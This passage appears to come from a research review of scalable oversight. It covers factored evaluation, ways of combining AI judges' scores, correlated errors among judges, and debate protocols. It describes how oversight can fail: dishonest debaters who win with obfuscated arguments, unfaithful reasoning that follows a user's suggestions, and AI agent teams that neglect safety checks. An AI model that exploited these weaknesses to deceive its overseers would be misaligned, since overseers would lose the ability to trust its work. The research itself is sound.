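Each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the model that sees nothing else. If a subquestion depends on the answer to another, the model first fills in that answer, for example replacing "Scooby-Doo" with "Great Dane". A final copy receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers and chooses between yes and no.

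The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one continuous text. To measure faithfulness, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on what it had written. They also added a user remark suggesting a wrong answer and measured how far accuracy fell.

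| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the subquestions separately made the reasoning more faithful on both measures but lowered accuracy by about four points. Wrong suggestions from the user had less influence because they don't reach every copy of the model. If the user writes that the answer is probably yes, the copy that estimates the size of a pouch isn't given that text. The final copy is given it, which may be why some of the effect remains. Using subquestions without separating them made the model *more* likely to follow the user's suggestion, so the improvement seems to come from the separation.

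Ought's judges accepted the claim about high-school activists because they couldn't see evidence that was in the missing context. Here, hiding context helped because it would have misled the model. Whoever splits the material has to know in advance which context is evidence and which is misleading. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. When the separate copy couldn't answer, the model sometimes repeated the question instead of rewording it.

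If an answer changes when the written reasoning changes, it depends on that reasoning, but the reasoning could still be wrong or incomplete. On another test, in which the correct choice in every example was "A", the three methods did about equally well. The study used one model, related to Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to split questions might remove the loss of accuracy.

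*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) tests training under such limits by comparing groups of small language models whose members each see only their own evidence with groups whose members see all of it. The restricted groups were better at combining familiar parts in new ways, and restricting models only at test time apparently could not replace this training. But the restriction also identified each model's part of the problem and gave the model less to process, so the reason for the benefit is unclear.

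The models in that study solve problems rather than judge work. They also communicate through long lists of numbers that a supervisor can't read, whereas readable steps were one of the main attractions of factored cognition. The 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues are closer to Ought's work because people did some of the pieces, although an AI model had often already answered most of them.

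### Two readings of an unfinished programme

Wei Dai commented on the forum post that announced the results, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), and asked whether this was Ought's last report on the subject. The experiments didn't seem very conclusive to him, and the further ones Ought had mentioned hadn't appeared. He asked what had happened and what it implied for the whole approach.

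The record can be read as evidence against splitting. Groups needed more than ten times as long as one person to answer an exam question, and players in the relay spent their turns catching up. Ought repeatedly moved to easier problems, from producing answers to evaluating them, then to a single branch, and finally to two-layer arguments about a one-page film review. Even then, judges rejected most of the true claims. If the meaning of a film review is hard to break up, that of a large research project is unlikely to be easier.

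Factories show that people can split many kinds of work very well, but overseers would have to split every question that matters to safety. If they couldn't split even one important question, a dangerous system could pass.

On the other reading, the trees were far too small to test the idea. Christiano's argument concerns enormous trees, in which trained models eventually do the work of whole branches, but the two 2018 experiments used about 100 hours of people's time in total. A few dozen volunteers who have never opened a physics textbook won't solve the book's hardest exercise in ten-minute turns, even if a vast number of them could. Ought also tended to choose tasks where success would have been impressive, so failure was likely even if the idea is sound.

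This defence is reasonable, but it means that the experiments provide very little evidence for or against large trees. They are more informative about what goes wrong in small trees, because the same fault appeared among the judges of claims about film reviews, the players in the programming relay and the language models. In each case, the people or models handled their piece sensibly, but the piece lacked something they needed. A larger tree would help only if another part of it supplied what was missing.

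Later experiments with people have mostly studied debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges who couldn't read a story did better with two opposing debaters than with one adviser, but that comparison doesn't test judges who each see only one step.

Ought predicted that a tree with five layers should reliably judge more kinds of claims than a tree with two, and testing this could settle much of the disagreement. In 2020, the test would have taken a large group of people many months. AI judges could now make all 2,722 of the original judgements in minutes, using a fresh copy for each step with no information from the other steps. Researchers could fix the percentile and threshold beforehand, let rebutters explain their objections in words, and have the same judges read the whole text for comparison. They would need new reviews, though, since current models were probably trained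 on Ebert's.

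## Combining many small judgements into one verdict

Once judges have ruled on the pieces, someone has to combine their rulings into a verdict on the whole. Ought rejected a claim if any step failed, and with that rule its judges rejected most of the true claims. A different rule would have led to different mistakes from the same estimates.

### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a model has produced three solutions to a problem, and a judge has estimated the chance that each step is right. Solution A has five steps at 0.90. Solution B also has five steps, with the third at 0.65 and the rest at 0.99. Solution C has three steps at 0.86.

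| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | C |
| Take the lowest | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.86 | A |
| Take the average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | B |
| Take the last | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 | B |

Multiplying the step scores gives the chance that every step is right, if errors on different steps are independent. It penalises longer solutions, so it favours C even though all of C's steps are less certain than A's. A model trained on this score could therefore raise its score by leaving steps out. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) compares multiplication with the geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product of n scores. In all 14 combinations of scoring model and test, deleting a step changed the winning answer more often under multiplication than under the geometric mean. The paper doesn't establish that the geometric mean picks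 the correct answer more often.

Taking the lowest score suits a proof, which fails if any step fails. Taking the average suits a report whose sections are independent. Here, though, averaging ranks B first, even though B has a one in three chance of containing a false step. A weighted sum lets important pieces count for more, but high scores elsewhere can still outweigh a fatal fault, as they can in a rubric.

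The choice sometimes matters less than this example suggests. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared rules for choosing among solutions to maths problems and found that the average score did slightly better than the lowest score. The researchers still used the lowest, because one error invalidates a proof. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) found that a product and a weighted sum performed about equally well once each had a suitable pass mark.

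The best way to combine step scores depends on what the scores mean. Some reward models are trained on how often solutions continued from a given step reach the known answer. Their scores estimate the chance of eventual success, so each score already reflects the steps before it, and multiplying the scores counts the same doubt several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last score worked much better than the product or the minimum for these models, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on verdicts about each step.

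### How accurate the pieces have to be

Suppose a judge who reads a whole output is right 60% of the time. Developers split the output into five pieces, and the judge must be right on all five for the overall verdict to be correct. If the judge is right on each piece with probability p and the errors are independent, the overall verdict is correct with probability p⁵. At 90% accuracy per piece, that is 59%, so splitting gains nothing. At 98% per piece, it is 90%.

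In general, if whole-output judging is right with probability w, splitting into n pieces pays only when

p > w^(1/n)

For w = 60%, the judge needs 90.3% accuracy on each piece with five pieces, 97.5% with 20 and 99.5% with 100. As the pieces get smaller, they must become easy enough to judge that accuracy meets this rising requirement. The requirement is lower if mistakes tend to occur together, because the same number of mistakes then affects fewer outputs. If all five verdicts were always right or wrong together, 90% accuracy on each piece would give 90% accuracy on the whole.

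The final verdict can also be right when some judgements of the pieces are wrong. Suppose half the outputs are sound, the others have one flawed piece each, and an objection to any piece rejects the whole output. A judge with only 78% accuracy on pieces gives the right final verdict 60% of the time, the same as whole-output judging. But the two methods would suit very different uses. This judge stops 92% of the flawed outputs, though in about one flawed output in seven it misses the flaw and objects to a sound piece instead. It accepts only 29% of the sound outputs. These error rates might be tolerable for keeping bad code out of a hospital, but they would make a poor training signal, because the judge would usually penalize the model for correct work.

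### Asking several judges about each piece

If errors are random, taking the majority verdict of several judges removes most of them. Three independent judges who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority 97% of the time, and five do so 99% of the time. Using five judges instead of one on each of the five pieces raises the chance that all five verdicts are correct from 59% to 96%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked for one move at a time and kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one,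 it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that is 99% accurate on each move and tries each move only once would almost certainly make a mistake within a thousand moves. By this formula, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system also discarded badly formatted answers, which suggested that the model had gone wrong in ways that might recur. The system completed all the moves correctly.

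The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. The puzzle is also already divided into steps, and a program can match each step's answer exactly. Judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion has neither advantage.

*Odds Law* (2026) explains that if each vote is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This often happens when judges look for errors. Suppose a judge notices the flaw in a bad proof on 40% of readings and objects to a good proof on 5%. A majority vote over five readings catches only 32% of the bad proofs, compared with 40% for a single reading. Rejecting a proof if any of the five readings raises an objection catches 92% of the bad proofs, but also rejects 23% of the good ones.

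*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with real proofs. Majority voting barely changed the results, while rejecting a proof if any reading found an error kept improving them as the number of readings grew. The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. On 300 competition proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 68% of the flawed ones in a single reading and 84% with this method, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

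Some of that fall came from errors in the answer key. Huang and colleagues examined 20 supposedly correct proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found that ten contained critical errors the human graders had missed. Only four of the objections were nonsense, compared with 18 out of 20 for a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Rejecting on any objection is therefore a good rule only for judges whose objections are usually sound.

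A probability model can make finer distinctions by using both error rates. In the example with five readings, an objection is eight times as likely for a bad proof as for a good one (40% against 5%), while an approval is 0.63 times as likely (60% against 95%). If half of all proofs are bad, multiplying the ratios for the five readings gives the odds that a proof is bad. The probability is 56% after one objection and four approvals, and 94% after two objections and three approvals. A developer could send the first proof to an expert and reject the second. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the readings err independently.

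### Errors that judges share

AI judges don't err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

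independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, the number could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with most people isn't always mistaken. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

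Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised the score to 72.2%. A probability model called Dawid-Skene, which infers each judge's error patterns from the votes, lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

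Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three models, each from a different company, provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

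Adding weaker models to a panel brings in different mistakes but doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models doubled that to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, and the three frontier models alone were right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel did best on a second dataset, about safety.

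The right correction also depends on which judges share the mistake. Discounting agreement among judges who usually err together helps when most judges fail on the same items, while counting the support from outside a group helps when only that small group shares a weakness. Hossain and colleagues found no rule that was best in both situations, so they trained a program to pick a rule using a small set of examples with trusted answers. The program chose a plain majority vote on all eight new fact-checking datasets.

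### Proofs that a machine can check

Splitting a judgement into smaller ones works best for formal proofs. A proof in a language such as Lean consists of steps that a program checks against fixed rules. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write that these checks are easy because every step has exactly one meaning and every unit states what it assumes and what it concludes. The verdicts on the steps then combine by logic. If each conclusion follows from its premises and no argument is circular, the theorem is true. Apart from bugs in the checker, the verdict on a long proof is therefore as reliable as the verdict on a short one.

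People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts a list of customers, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer satisfies it, because an empty list is in order. The proof would be valid, so checking its steps wouldn't reveal the problem. But reading one statement carefully is much less work than reading the proof.

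Barkallah and colleagues tried to keep some of these advantages for proofs in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. A judge checks one module at a time, assuming the results that module cites are correct. Another model reads all the objections, decides which are serious and gives the verdict. This last step uses a further judgement instead of a fixed rule because some objections concern only typos.

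In one proof, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The judge saw the difference when the earlier result was stated beside the step that relied on it. The modules kept the context needed to check the step, which Ought's short quotations often failed to do.

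They also tested the method on 16 attempts at research problems in which expert referees had found 24 errors. Before checking any steps, a model confirmed that the theorem was the one the problem had asked for. In one run, judging by modules found 66% of the errors and judging the whole proof found 54%, and both had a similar share of false alarms. In a separate test on 100 research papers with a smaller model, both methods missed around 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

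### When the pieces still need judgement

Most safety research can't be written as a proof. Bowkis and colleagues consider how AI agents and people might assess whether the next AI system is scheming. The assessment would be a probability based on many experiments, and they see two obstacles to building it from small judgements.

Some of the pieces remain hard to judge. People can often judge well without clear criteria, just as they can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one, but trouble comes when their judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a new theory corrected them. In safety research, the correction may come too late, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before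 anyone finds the mistake.

Splitting the assessment might produce the question of how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a model that wasn't trained that way. Experts could disagree about this even if they had read everything relevant. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each such question is easier to judge than the original, but they consider it unknown how often that is true in safety research.

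The other obstacle is that the evidence is correlated. The AI agents that write the papers may share weights and training data, the papers share methods, and their human reviewers share biases. Checking pairs of papers for a common cause isn't enough, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

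### Ten findings and one assumption

Suppose ten findings each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems form their goals. If that theory has a 10% chance of being false, and every finding would be wrong if it were, then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten.

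A reviewer who checked each finding separately would see no difference between these cases. Each finding can still have a 20% chance of being wrong if it has an 11% chance of failing for its own reasons when the theory is true. The correlation between errors in any two findings is then 0.44, close to what Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured among AI judges.

Even the formula for effective judges understates the risk here. It treats the ten findings as equivalent to two independent ones, which would both be wrong only 4% of the time, but the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. The formula describes how much an average varies, whereas a safety assessment has to allow for all the findings being wrong together. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would not reduce the 10% risk, but testing the theory itself could.

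Bowkis and colleagues trace this problem to Christiano's 2020 proposal for learning the prior. The aim was to have people's beliefs, and not the habits of a neural network, determine how an AI system generalises to new questions. A machine would search for a set of background assumptions, Z, that people find plausible and that explains known data. *notes on learning the prior* writes the score for Z as

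log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

The sum measures how well someone who accepted Z would predict each known answer yᵢ from its question xᵢ. It is easy to split up because, even if Z is as large as a library, a person predicting one answer needs only a few pages of it. But P(Z) is the probability that the whole library is right, and nobody can read all of it. People also can't rate each page separately and multiply the ratings, because the pages depend on one another.

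### Faults that are nobody's job

Dividing the work can also change how carefully each participant checks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals with the data they had, so they had to choose which to sacrifice.

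Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than one agent working alone. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news task.

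Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

The study covered agents doing work, not judges evaluating it, and used only Claude models. But a judge with one file out of forty is in a similar position to a coder with one module out of eight, and may reasonably assume that someone else is checking how the files fit together. Judges might also check their own pieces less carefully when they are part of a group. An experiment could test this by telling some judges that they are the only reviewer.

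### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with correlated evidence but tested none of them. One is to condense many papers into a few. Another is to test whether AI agents can forecast groups of related events. This would expose an agent that correctly gives each of ten events a 20% chance but is far off about the chance that all ten happen. In a third, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team would try to find them with AI help.

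Safety engineers partly solve this problem with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. For the ten findings, the diagram would include the shared theory as a separate item with its own 10% chance of being false, and the calculation would then give the right answer. But the diagram can't account for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

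Bowkis and colleagues also call for new methods of oversight that handle correlation, and for trials in which non-experts use them on problems that experts can mark. A related project, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, would train a model to split hard tasks into parts that a weaker model can do reliably, and reward it when the recombined answer is correct. Its published 2025 plan leaves open whether good behaviour on every part implies good behaviour on the whole. Giving the reward also requires knowing whether the final answer is correct, which is easy for a maths problem, but overseers lack that knowledge for a safety assessment.

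## Debate, where the pieces are chosen by someone trying to win

Combining forty verdicts is difficult partly because there are so many, and debate aims to need only one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. One system answers a question and splits its argument into smaller claims. An opponent, rewarded if the first system loses, attacks the claim that looks weakest. They argue about that claim in the same way, until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

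### Following one disagreement to the bottom

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program and another reviews it.

1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step and concludes that the value is right.
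3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a software library, and says the library doesn't behave that way.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

A human judge can now look up the version number without reading the rest of the change. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debate goes five levels deep, the full argument has 100,000 claims at its lowest level, but the judge rules on only one of them.

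Debate should favour the honest side. If a false claim is validly split into smaller claims, at least one of those must also be false. An opponent who can spot the false one picks it, and does the same at each level until the judge reaches a claim that is plainly false. If the original claim is true and its defender splits it into true pieces, the debate ends in a true statement whichever pieces the opponent picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power could in principle settle far more complex problems this way, provided the debaters had unlimited computing power.

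Debate also avoids the accumulation of errors, because the judge has to get only one piece right. However, the debaters choose that piece, and a losing debater will look for one that the judge gets wrong. The judge must also be able to tell whether the smaller claims would establish the larger one, which Ought's judges often couldn't do. The opponent must also be able to find the false piece.

### When nobody can find the false step

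Sometimes the opponent can't find the flaw in an argument, because a dishonest debater has split an easy question into pieces so hard that neither side knows which one is false. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments with people as debaters. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments emerged naturally in that work, which suggests that AI systems might come to use them during training too.

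For example, suppose Alice, the first debater, falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. She splits this into the claims that it has no divisors from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61, and none from 62 to 92. She can stop at 92 because any larger factor would have to be multiplied by one below 92 to give 8,633. Bob, her opponent, picks the last range, and a few splits later the judge divides 8,633 by 89 and gets exactly 97.

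Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know Alice's claim is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method could find them in practical time, so Bob has to guess which range contains a factor. If Alice splits each range into ten, he has roughly a one-in-ten chance of guessing right at each of about 300 levels. He will almost certainly lead the judge to a number that doesn't divide the original, and Alice will win.

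Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so the trick takes her very little effort. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because a sound argument whose steps are hard to check would look the same.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023. The defender writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of splitting claims as the debate goes along. The opponent looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only the disputed one. Alice could not write out a division for each of roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible factors, so she would have no argument to submit.

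An honest debater with limited computing power can always win under these rules. But the method handles fewer problems, because the full argument has to be short enough to write out. To defend the change to a program, the coder would have to explain in advance why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. If the argument were a tree of 100,000 small claims, the defender would have to write all of them, even though the judge would read only one.

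### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each piece is to be true. Alice, the prover, then tries to profit from his mistakes. Slightly simplified, the protocol works like this:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a starting reward that is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
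2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A program draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
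5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the last level, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward at each level is

stake × s × (result − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability, the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Suppose Bob gives a claim a 70% chance and then assigns probabilities to its subclaims that together imply 40%. If Alice said "too high", she gains 0.3 times the stake on average. Bob can avoid this by being consistent, but his final estimate still has to match what the human says.

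An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, one of which is false, though neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she will gain 0.1 times the stake nine times in ten and lose 0.9 times the stake once in ten, which averages zero. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

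Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every subclaim and uses a stable split, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the split is to errors, with lower values meaning greater stability. The other guarantee limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she adopts, Bob has a reply that holds her average reward to at most

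(share of questions she gets right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where Bob can make η smaller by doing more computation. An Alice who is right on 60% of questions therefore earns at most 60% of what an always honest Alice can count on, plus η.

Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. With three subclaims this factor is 512, but with ten it is over a billion. So Alice must split claims into only a few subclaims at a time.

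Bob must also be able to think of whatever Alice can. Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution and previously at the UK AI Security Institute, says that the two should be the same or similar models, and that Bob should have access to Alice's reasoning or context. A stronger Alice could make arguments that she can work through but Bob can't answer.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

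A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever the answers to the subclaims change at random and each changes with probability at most δ, the verdict on the whole claim changes with probability at most ρδ. This must hold for every δ, whether the errors in the answers are independent or correlated in any way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies support a drug. Suppose 40 out of 60 do. Reversing ten of those 40 at random is just enough to remove the majority, but each of the 40 has only a 1 in 4 chance of being reversed, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps is much more fragile. Reversing one step at random always breaks the proof, but each step has only a 1 in 100 chance of being reversed, so ρ is 100. The number of debates developers must run to get a useful training signal grows roughly with ρᵈ. With three levels, ρᵈ is 64 for the drug and a million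 for the proof.

If no stable split exists, Alice loses even if she is truthful, while false claims still fail. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting good work, as most of the rules for combining objections do. If Alice simply claimed that each of the forty files in the rewritten login system was sound, one missing session check would make the whole claim false. She would do better to offer many overlapping tests, so that the outcome doesn't depend on any single one. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check, leaving debate to the claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

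Irving stresses that Alice must know the answers to her subclaims. Otherwise, she could use a mathematical trick to restate almost any problem in a redundant form. The restatement would look stable because it has plenty of independent evidence, but she wouldn't know whether that evidence was true.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

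### Letting the opponent reject a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into pieces and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose a piece for the debate to continue on.

Suppose Alice claims that 40 of 60 published papers support a statistical assumption. If most papers don't support it, at least ten of her 40 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single false claim could be enough to deceive the judge, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects to the split instead. When the rule for combining pieces is more complicated than a majority, Bob solves an optimisation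 problem to find how often he should pick each piece.

At each level he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false piece. With three levels and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates have a 95% chance. If every claim had 60 pieces, the full tree would contain 216,000.

The guarantee also applies to every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Bob also has one strategy that works against any Alice, while in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on hers. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

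They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but whose workings are unknown to the designers. To do substantially better, researchers would need to use some knowledge of how people judge.

They would also need it because the proofs assume the human answer is correct. If people wrongly reject 5% of true statements, then in 190 debates about a true claim, each ending in a human verdict, they will wrongly "expose" an honest Alice nine or ten times. Asking several people each question would help only with mistakes they don't share.

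### When people are wrong in a consistent way

Irving describes debate as a shortcut for an enormous computation in which people answer every question in a tree of small questions. Debate is safe only if the full computation would be safe even with small disturbances, and if training produces behaviour close to that computation. Systematic human error violates the first condition regardless of what the debaters do. Irving is particularly concerned about using debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

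In 2025 he proposed a rule to deal with some of these errors. He assumed that a human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. Under the rule, Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and overwrite the judge's answers to them however he likes.

For example, suppose ε is 1% and a judge is always wrong about one obscure area of cryptography that makes up less than 1% of questions. A dishonest Alice could steer the debate to that area if there were no rule, but the rule lets an honest Bob replace the wrong answers with right ones. A dishonest Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so an honest Alice wins only if her argument doesn't depend on any particular 1% of questions. Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.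 He is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob receives the original question but before the debate starts. For any question that would go to the judge, Cliff says whether to overwrite the answer. Developers reset him to his saved state each time so that he can't adapt his replies to the debate. They also test him on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Alice and Bob know what Cliff will do and can plan accordingly. But Cliff must work out in advance what he would object to, which could be very hard in a large debate.

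The rule also depends heavily on the choice of μ. If μ is the ordinary mix of questions that people receive, the strange questions that trained debaters ask might be so rare that Bob could overwrite nearly all of them. Alice would then lose even when she was right. If μ is the mix that trained debaters produce, developers will struggle to find out how often people are wrong about those questions.

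### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers. He also suggested that developers could set ε by raising it until debate stopped being useful for the work they wanted done, such as safety research, and then lowering it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, but it doesn't reveal whether people are wrong more often than that.

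Dai's other objection was that the rule might defeat almost every hard claim. He imagined replacing the human judge with a device that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that one program stops. Bob can overwrite every answer that bears on that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove the result without the device.

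The same problem could arise with people. Suppose μ contains ten million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 100,000 answers. If every argument about the safety of one login system relies on the same 500 questions, he can overwrite all of them. Measuring ε only on questions about that system would limit him to five, but this requires the much stronger assumption that people are right on 99% of those questions. Dai's objection therefore seems serious for narrow claims in areas where people's mistakes cluster.

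In a related exchange, Dai argued that training the debaters could itself expose judges to questions they can't answer reliably. A judge might give a confused answer to an unfamiliar type of question, or need years of philosophical thought to answer it well. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from ordinary ones, but accepted that if most useful questions were like that, debate would not be competitive.

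He also suggested writing parts of a subject down formally, so that fewer answers depend on human judgement. Dai doubted that this would work for philosophy, where formal theories have often looked convincing until someone found a flaw. Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works for many problems. Dai replied that relying on Newtonian physics for every question about physics would be disastrous, especially with adversaries around. He also worried that it is very hard to talk people out of a wrong philosophical idea once they accept it.

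Irving answered that people noticed the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had a replacement. Overseers with an imperfect theory could still judge an argument that a question lies beyond the theory's limits, and refuse to rely on an answer. This would limit what people could safely use AI for, even if the AI had a better theory. Irving acknowledged that this restriction is acceptable only if people can survive without the better theory, for instance in a contest with other AI systems.

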